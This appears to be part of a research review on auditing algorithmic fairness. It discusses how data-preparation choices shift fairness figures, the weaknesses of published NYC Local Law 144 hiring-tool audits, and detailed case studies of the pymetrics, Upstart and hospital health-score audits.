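This was a single case study, and Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same choices matter most elsewhere. There is also some doubt about the ranking method, which fits a random forest to the results and divides up the variance in the forest's predictions. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case in which two choices mattered only in combination, and the method wrongly ranked a third choice above them. They propose grouping analyses that differ in only one choice, then averaging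 the variance within these groups. But their artificial case had only eight combinations, and the two methods mostly agreed on two well-known psychology datasets once both included interactions, so the top of the insurance ranking is probably correct.

A choice with a small average effect can still have a large effect in rare cases. In another artificial example, Rewolinski and colleagues included a choice that made no difference in 98.4% of comparisons and cut accuracy by 30 points in the rest. It ranked last of 12 by average effect and first by largest effect. An auditor looking for harm to a small group should calculate both the average and the largest effect.

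A wide range of fairness results is not enough to show that data preparation caused it. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models on 44 datasets, using seven methods meant to reduce unfairness and a baseline with none. Demographic parity gaps again ran from 0 to 1, but the researchers prepared every dataset with the same default settings, so the spread came from differences between datasets, methods and random splits.

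### Ordinary choices and selective reporting

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes a dishonest use of this freedom, in which an organisation tries several protected features or fairness measures and reports only the favourable results. The paper models the idea on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

An auditor cannot tell from the figures alone whether an analyst dropped incomplete files routinely or to get a better result. Suppose one analyst drops them because the software does so by default, as is common. Another calculates the impact ratio with and without the incomplete files, gets 0.73 and 1, and reports only the 1. Both give the auditor the same 830 rows and the same result. No test of the data can reveal the second analyst's other calculation, because the data contain no record of it.

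This problem affects Meding and Hagendorff's own main example, the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company that built the tool, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Because overall reoffending rates differed between the groups, the tool could not satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but they also write that they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. If neither did, the two sides had different ideas of fairness, and "hacking" is the wrong word for their dispute.

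An auditor should therefore report how a data preparation choice affects the figures and leave questions of motive to someone who can read the vendor's emails and earlier drafts. The most useful defence is for the auditor to write down, before the audit, which groups, measures and exclusions to use. Meding and Hagendorff recommend such registration, along with publishing unfavourable results. They also discuss stricter significance tests for analyses that make many comparisons. Those tests guard against false accusations but do little against a vendor that hopes for no finding, because they are more likely to miss a real gap.

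### Raw samples, records and alternative results

The most direct remedy is a random sample of the original applications, including those rejected before scoring, with the final decision on each. In the opening example, a sample of 400 applications would include about 200 from each group and would typically give a gap of 13 points, plus or minus 10. That is enough to detect a gap that doesn't appear in the auditor's copy. The auditor should draw the sample, because one selected by the vendor would have the same weakness as the vendor's copy. Even the original applications leave out people who were put off applying.

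Recording each transformation takes less work. The record should list every step between the application and the model, with the number of people in each group before and after. The first two rows of the opening table are such a record, and they are enough to reveal the problem. FairGround, the software that accompanies *Bias Begins with Data*, shows that this is practical. It makes each step an explicit setting, including how to handle blanks, merge groups and define the label, and lets users export the data after every step. A vendor could keep a similar record for its own pipeline. The record would show what the vendor did, but not how other choices would have changed the results.

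To see how data preparation changes the fairness figures, the auditor needs results under alternative choices. Varying the evaluation is easy because it only requires recalculating figures for the same model. An auditor with query access can do some of this alone, for instance by merging groups further or, if the model returns scores, by moving the threshold. Varying the training data requires the vendor to train new models, though perhaps not many. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their combinations of choices, about 600 models, they identified the most important choices almost perfectly, although the order of the minor ones was unreliable.

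Alternative results also need a baseline. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that recommend one of several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the reruns also drew different samples of people, which added variation. Still, an auditor who published only the first figure would have blamed missing labels for what was largely ordinary instability between runs.

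*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends planning a multiverse analysis in advance and presenting it as a way to find which defensible choices change a conclusion, rather than as conclusive. In the opening example, leaving out the 170 people with incomplete files is not a defensible way to calculate the lender's impact ratio for applicants, because the lender refused them. That ratio is 0.73, and the ratio of 1 describes only the people whom the classifier scored. An auditor should therefore not report an impact ratio "between 0.73 and 1", which would suggest that the true figure could be anywhere in that range.

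## What published bias audits of hiring tools contain

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers to have their hiring tools audited every year, publish the results, and give candidates certain notices, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law. The published results show what auditors do when a law requires an audit and an employer pays for it.

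The law applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same tool can therefore need an audit at one employer but not at another. The law places its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors.

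### The required calculations

For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the groups' selection rates. § 5-301 of the Rules of the City of New York, *Bias Audit*, gives an example. The tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor must also report how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or race is unknown (250 in the example). The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its size and selection rate.

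When a tool gives only a score, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Few employers are likely to use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio based on scoring rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 14 from the first group and 6 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

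Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. It does not adopt the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a selection process that disadvantages a group. In the city's example of a scoring tool, the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, based on 12 people. The law would not stop the employer from using that tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

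### Who supplies the data

These calculations require only a table of past outcomes, so an auditor can complete them without querying the tool. In the city's first example, the vendor collects records from several employers and gives them to the auditor. According to the National Law Review, audits use the employer's own records by default, with exceptions for employers that have too few records or have never used the tool.

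Past records have an advantage over queries because they describe real applicants and the outcomes the tool gave them. But the table may omit people whom an employer turned away before the tool assessed them, as in the earlier example of the lender that refused incomplete files.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that published audits did not typically report what access the auditor had. They also cite interviews in which auditors said they had serious difficulty obtaining data. An auditor hired by the employer often needs records from a vendor that has no duty under the law to provide them. Some auditors said that non-disclosure agreements got in the way, and one described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. The same auditor said that the city gives almost no guidance on which records to use, so someone acting in bad faith could choose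 those that produce excellent results.

### Finding the audits

DCWP keeps no public register of audits, as far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell. They searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites for 18 months. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering the tools of 22 vendors. Some reports covered several tools or jobs, so the researchers counted 116 separate audits. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers had to leave out one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

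The 44 reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Wright and colleagues had found similarly few in late 2023, when 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs.

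Some employers also pay for an audit and then keep it private. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers told interviewers they had such clients. The researchers also know of one employer that took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The reason is unknown, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. But employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them. Published audits therefore probably show more favourable results than the full set of audits would.

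### How often the ratios fall below 0.8

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The second figure is higher partly because it counts audits, each of which can contain many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, 42% of full audits would contain at least one. The rest of the difference could come from Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger sample.

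A single low impact ratio is also weak evidence that a tool selects groups at different rates. Suppose a tool selects half of every group in the long run. In a group of 30 applicants, it has a 10% chance of selecting 11 or fewer, which would put that group's impact ratio below 0.8 when compared with a group selected at a rate of 50%. Audits must compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, which makes low ratios even more common. The city's rules do not require confidence intervals, so readers have to work out for themselves which ratios are meaningful.

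In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, all of the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women, where the groups are larger. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate. The other sets had no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance and others probably reflect real differences, but the published tables often don't contain enough information to tell which.

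The arithmetic was sometimes unreliable. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, mostly because the auditor had compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

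In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x people have no recorded race, and all of them could belong to the group in question, then the group's true selection rate lies between

selected/(applicants + x) and (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

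where "selected" and "applicants" are the known numbers for that group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all x people, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's published rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

If all 250 people left out of the city's own example have no recorded race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, or 27% to 66%. The impact ratio, published as 0.84, could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

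In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of impact ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share of ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 fell to 28%. In the city's example, this assumption adds 38 people to the 390 Black applicants and gives a range of 0.77 to 0.94.

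Even 28% is a worst-case figure, because the lower limit still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. The 28% also includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. It therefore shows how many results the missing data leave uncertain, not the share of results that hide a violation.

The employer or vendor could narrow these ranges with data it already has, because it knows how many of the 250 people of unknown race the tool selected. If the tool selected 120, at most 130 of the 250 were rejected Black applicants, and the lower limit on the impact ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex, whereas the city currently requires only their number.

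### Borrowed and invented data

About three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The city lets an auditor combine such records from several employers and kinds of job. Readers of an audit on an employer's website often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. The job was unclear in 62% of audits.

Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Reports published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers would be a legitimate reason for this. But a JetBlue applicant who reads the company's audit would reasonably think it describes how JetBlue's applicants fared.

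Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the city defines as any data other than historical data. It allows such data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The quality of the test data varied widely. In some audits, a random number generator produced the scores for invented applicants, so groups' scores differed only by chance and did not reflect how the real tool would behave. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. The researchers could not determine what type of data the remaining 9% of reports used.

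Readers often would not learn of these problems from the headline results. One tool's dashboard marked every result green, for "clear", based only on test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

### Passing overall and failing by job

Pooling can mislead even when the records are real and complete. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses warehouse and finance jobs to illustrate the problem. The numbers below are made up.

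| Job | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 150 of 300 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 220 of 400 (55%) | 235 of 400 (59%) | 1.07 |

The tool recommends group B at half the rate of group A for the finance job, and at no higher a rate than group A for the warehouse job. Group B has the higher rate over both jobs combined only because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends most people.

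Pooling can also create an apparent disparity that doesn't exist within either job. If the tool recommended 70% of both groups for the warehouse and 30% of both for finance, each job would have an impact ratio of 1. But if three quarters of group A applied to finance and three quarters of group B applied to the warehouse, the pooled rates would be 40% for group A and 60% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

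Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the first kind of error on a large scale. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games, for about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor trained a model for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of good candidates.

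Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor's tools pass the four-fifths rule comfortably. The vendor's researchers had earlier published pooled results with the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 10.6% of the positions they could test had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants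 at the rate of the most favoured group in each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of these disparities. The impact ratio fell below 0.8 in only one group, architecture and engineering, where it did so for both Black and Asian applicants. That group contained about ten testable positions.

The result especially weakens the case for pooled audits because pymetrics built different models for different clients. Each applicant is scored by one of those models, and a pooled ratio does not describe any of them. Federal guidelines also call for assessing adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same, and note that the city's example appears to merge the records of several employers. The city's law is less clearly at fault, because Cen and Alur describe it as defining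 a bias audit in terms of job category as well as sex and race. However, the calculations required by DCWP's rules do not separate jobs.

Many jobs have too few applicants to test separately. The researchers required at least 30 applicants who reported a given race, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had that many Black applicants. A test on 30 people would miss many real differences, so a position that passes may still disadvantage a group. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing both the pooled ratio and a table by job, with the number of applicants in every cell.

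Missing data affected this study too, since 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, because they could not test many positions or count many of the people affected. That seems right for the number of affected positions and applications, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on who chose not to answer.

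The study covers one vendor, and its records end before Local Law 144 took effect. It uses a single cut-off score of 0.5, while some employers sorted applicants into three or more tiers. The researchers did not know whom the employers hired or how well the scores predicted job performance, so they could not determine whether any employer had broken the law. An impact ratio below 0.8 can start an investigation, and an employer can respond with evidence that the test accurately measures what the job requires.

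### What became public

Despite their faults, the New York audits publicly disclose figures that regulators would rarely have seen before. Wright and colleagues explain that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, would typically need to pursue a complaint to get them. Now anyone can read how often a named vendor's tool selected Black women or Asian men, at least for employers that publish their audits. Gerchick and colleagues have combined the audits into a public dataset, with code for adding more. They could criticize the audits for missing races, random scores and duplicate results only because the audits were public.

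Half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8, and employers published these figures even though doing so could hurt them in court. A pass mark might make the audits more useful to applicants, but it would also give employers and vendors a stronger reason to look for data that produce a passing result.

Applicants have benefited little from the audits. Trained students often failed to find one within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The main users so far have been researchers and, through their work, the people who check on the city.

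### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

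Timko and Schmidt give a second account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including the silent duplicates. They say the potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from lists published by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the agency was checking employers that had already published something.

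DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find the others, and few people complained. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants who do get through may have little to report, since they usually cannot see how the tool treated anyone else.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. A demonstration could at least show that a tool exists and produces the kind of output reported in the audit, which a table of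 impact ratios cannot. The agency declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some.

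## Audits in which the auditor saw more than answers

New York's auditors have mostly worked from tables of past outcomes. A few auditors elsewhere have read a vendor's source code, retrained its model, or compared its scores with independent records of the people it scored. Three such cases are well documented. A fourth, the 2026 study of hiring records by Bommasani and colleagues, provides a way to check the first case.

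### The code behind a hiring test

pymetrics, the vendor in that study, claimed that every model it released complied with the four-fifths rule. In 2020 it hired computer scientists from Northeastern University to check this, and Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report what they found.

pymetrics trains each client's model to distinguish the client's best employees from a sample of other people who have played its games. It then runs the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each protected group. The model can go live only if the lowest pass rate by race, and by sex, is at least 80% of the highest. pymetrics applies the test with the pass mark at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th.

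The company and the university agreed by contract that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, test combinations of race and sex, or ask whether the games predict job performance. Within those limits, the auditors chose their own tests and kept them secret from pymetrics. The company paid the university a $104,465 grant, all of which, according to Wilson and colleagues, arrived before they delivered their findings. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it publicly, but it could not veto publication. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

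The auditors received a blank copy of the code that pymetrics uses to build models, the completed code for seven recent clients, and the full data for one of them. The code correctly calculated impact ratios for all seven groups that federal regulators define, five by race and two by sex. It did not use race or sex to train the models. The auditors also fed it skewed and invented employee data to test whether a dishonest client could get a biased model released. None of their attempts succeeded.

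The auditors found a gap in pymetrics' safeguards, which was that the software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. An auditor who could only query a finished model could not have learned any of this. The auditors also did not need SHAP, because they had the code and the training data, and the models were simple enough to interpret directly.

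The last test concerned data engineering, specifically how pymetrics handles missing values. It replaces each one with the median for that feature, and some groups had more missing values than others. The groups also played differently. Men and women differed on 19 of the 64 features by one statistical test and on 30 by another. The auditors filled in the bias group's missing values by several other methods and recalculated the impact ratios. The model still passed with the pass mark set as high as the 80th percentile. This is good evidence that the choice of median did not matter much, but it comes from one client's model. The auditors did not test the effect of dropping players who missed more than two games, which pymetrics also does.

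### What the contract left out

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* calls the pymetrics audit much more thorough than one that the hiring vendor HireVue commissioned, in which the auditor examined only documents. It also notes that the pymetrics auditors did not disclose bias statistics for finished models. They did chart the ratios for the one model whose data they had. Brookings recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith. Wilson and colleagues assumed it when they took the code and data to be representative of what pymetrics used, although they also watched an employee build and release a model.

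Wilson told HR Brew (2022) that pymetrics had passed overall but that he had not tested the platform's validity. An employer would have to show that validity to defend a low impact ratio. The audit excluded combined groups partly for legal reasons. pymetrics was interested in testing them but feared that choosing a less accurate model to protect groups that regulators did not recognise could lead to a legal dispute.

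The audit's most serious omission was real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the pymetrics positions they could test, using records that run from before the audit to two years after it. Both results can be right, because the applicants for a job can differ from the people in the bias group. Suppose a model passes only people who play cautiously, and half of each demographic group in the bias group plays that way. The impact ratio is then 1. If 60% of one demographic group's applicants for a particular job play cautiously and only 40% of the other's do, the ratio for that job is 0.67.

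Wilson and colleagues had warned that they could not directly audit whether the bias group resembled job applicants. They were somewhat reassured that the company retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit's agreed scope did not include this practice. The audit therefore confirmed that pymetrics ran the test it described, but not how often groups of real applicants passed at similar rates. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked about the later study.

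### Prices, approvals and proxies at Upstart

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model approves and prices consumer loans for partner banks, partly based on applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of some minority-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

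The three parties set the questions together. They asked whether any variable worked as a proxy for a protected characteristic, whether outcomes differed by group, and whether a fairer model could predict just as well. Relman Colfax did not disclose in its final report who paid for the work.

Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results do not settle the original dispute.

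Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports, describes how the monitor tested the model. The monitor could analyse applicants' data, train new versions of the model, and run their predictions through Upstart's loan pricing and approval software. But it did much of this on a replica of the model, and for the first proxy tests it saw placeholders instead of most variables' names. It also relied on group labels that Upstart supplied. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know applicants' race, so Upstart had estimated it from surnames and addresses.

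Upstart's model predicts the chances that a borrower will default or repay early, and its software converts these into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum, the applicant is refused. Banks with lower maximums therefore tend to have larger gaps in approvals and smaller gaps in price. The monitor used the bank with the most permissive limits, which probably made the approval gap look smaller and the price gap larger.

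To measure price gaps, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of rates among all applicants, and treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, one group could pay 1.8 points more on average without the gap exceeding that limit. Black, Hispanic and female applicants had somewhat worse rates on average, but none of the gaps exceeded 0.30.

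For approvals, the monitor calculated impact ratios against a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants, and investigated any below 0.90. Only the ratio for Black applicants was that low, both in early 2021 and in later data. The public reports omit the exact figure.

The monitor defined a proxy narrowly, as a variable that helps Upstart's model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. It first tried to predict each characteristic from all of Upstart's variables. The table gives the results as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct.

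| Characteristic | Guessing from group sizes | Linear model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the variables predicted age well but not race or sex. The conclusion about sex is debatable, since the linear model's score was more than a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect. The race labels were estimates, so even a variable that identified race exactly would not have scored 1.

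To test for age proxies, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. Within a single age group, a pure proxy for being over 62 should not improve predictions. The variables still improved them slightly, so they carried some other information. For one set of variables unrelated to credit, Upstart supplied SHAP values showing nearly identical average and median contributions for older and younger applicants. In its third report under the same title (2022), Relman Colfax treats this as further evidence against a proxy. The SHAP values are weak evidence without the background data, and Upstart calculated them itself.

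These tests do not rule out proxies. The model can combine several harmless variables into a stand-in for race, and the monitor could not inspect such combinations inside the model.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

In US disparate-impact cases, a court asks in turn whether a practice harms one group disproportionately, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. The monitor had found a gap in approvals for Black applicants. It assumed for the sake of argument that Upstart's model met a legitimate need, then looked for an alternative.

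The auditor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables, retrained the model on each with adjusted settings, and measured both accuracy and the gaps between groups. Two of the new models stood out. This search required more than query access, because queries can test only the existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
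| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Change in loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error is in units of Upstart's own confidential measure. The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's outcome correctly, which the monitor knew was false. The model overpredicted defaults, and nobody knows how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

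The monitor favoured Model 2, which predicted defaults about as well as the existing model, but Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions, including the same rule for deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough.

### The impasse over accuracy

Upstart rejected that rule. Suppose an existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five sets of test loans, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each set. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average of 505 falls within that margin. Upstart would compare the two models on each set and conclude that the alternative is worse, because its error is higher every time.

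Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a model is less accurate. According to Upstart, its business depends on banks and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy, so even a small loss matters. The 2022 report supports this, since Upstart typically replaces a model for a gain of as little as 1 point, and Model 2 would have lost 4.8 points.

The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. It trained a simplified model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following months. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables. It also argued that the existing model is built to do well on Upstart's measure, so alternatives will usually score a little worse.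 If Upstart insists on equal accuracy, it may rarely adopt an alternative, however thorough the search.

That is a good argument against requiring exact equality, but it does not justify the monitor's margin, which depends on the number of sets of test loans. With five sets it was 10 points, and with the 15 that Upstart uses it would have been closer to 5. More sets would shrink it further without changing how much money a given error costs. A limit based on expected losses would have addressed the disagreement more directly.

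The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. That question is now less pressing for non-housing loans, at least while the CFPB's 2026 amendment on disparate impact remains in effect.

### Claims that the monitor did not check

Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It developed its own search method, which uses a second model to detect group differences and reduce them in the first. Upstart told the monitor that the method could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this, according to Relman Colfax's final report (2024). Upstart cited the method's cost and planned to use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, while the monitor wanted it used below 0.90.

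The parties described the outcome differently. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's head of government affairs welcomed what he called the monitor's confirmation that the model causes no price gaps and uses no variables tied to a protected characteristic. Both statements go further than the evidence. The monitor found price gaps below its threshold, and it found no proxies but could not rule them out. He also said that Upstart's measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, a claim nobody outside the company had tested. The Legal Defense Fund's lawyer concluded that regulators need to give lenders more guidance.

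### A health score that predicted cost

In the third case, the researchers got their data from a hospital that used the vendor's product. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that helps hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra care. They chose their own questions, and a health care foundation funded the work with a grant. They had the scores, the data used to compute them, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

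The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. For instance, their diabetes was less well controlled and their blood pressure was higher.

The cause was the label, because the vendor had trained the score to predict how much a patient's care would cost, while its customers used it to judge how much care a patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, in part because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

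Query access would not have revealed this, and could have suggested the opposite. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in the study but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so an auditor who compared selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured them. The score did not use race as an input, so interventional SHAP would have given race a value of zero. Even records of later spending would have looked reassuring, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. An auditor could have learned from the source code that the score predicted cost, but would also have needed a separate measure of health to find out how poorly cost reflected need.

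Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is a measure of the disparity, and a better label would not necessarily remove all of it. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions.

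The vendor repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined cost with health. With this label, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

The choice of label is still debatable. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses, so it may understate need among people with poor access to care. Extra care also does not always help the sickest patients most, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to select the patients who would benefit most.

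### Access and findings

| Audit | Access beyond answers | What the access revealed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics, 2020 | Source code for seven clients, full data for one | The code ran the promised fairness test, but staff could bypass it | Results for real applicants, combined groups, whether the games predict performance |
| pymetrics, 2026 study | Records of about 4.2 million applications | Adverse impact in individual positions | Who was hired, whether the scores predicted performance |
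| Upstart, 2020 to 2024 | Applicant and loan data, ability to retrain the model | Alternatives with smaller approval gaps, and their cost in accuracy | How much accuracy a lender must give up, proxies formed inside the model, Upstart's own search method |
| Health-risk score, 2019 | Scores, model inputs, medical records | Predicted cost understated Black patients' needs | Undiagnosed illness, which patients would benefit most |

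## Methods for checking that the vendor's answers are true

A vendor that recognises an auditor may give it different answers from those it gives ordinary users. Sampling theory doesn't protect against this, because a confidence interval calculated from altered answers looks just like one from true answers. Vendors can usually recognise an audit because regulators tend to announce it. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had selectively cleaned up what Japanese regulators would find in its public library of adverts.

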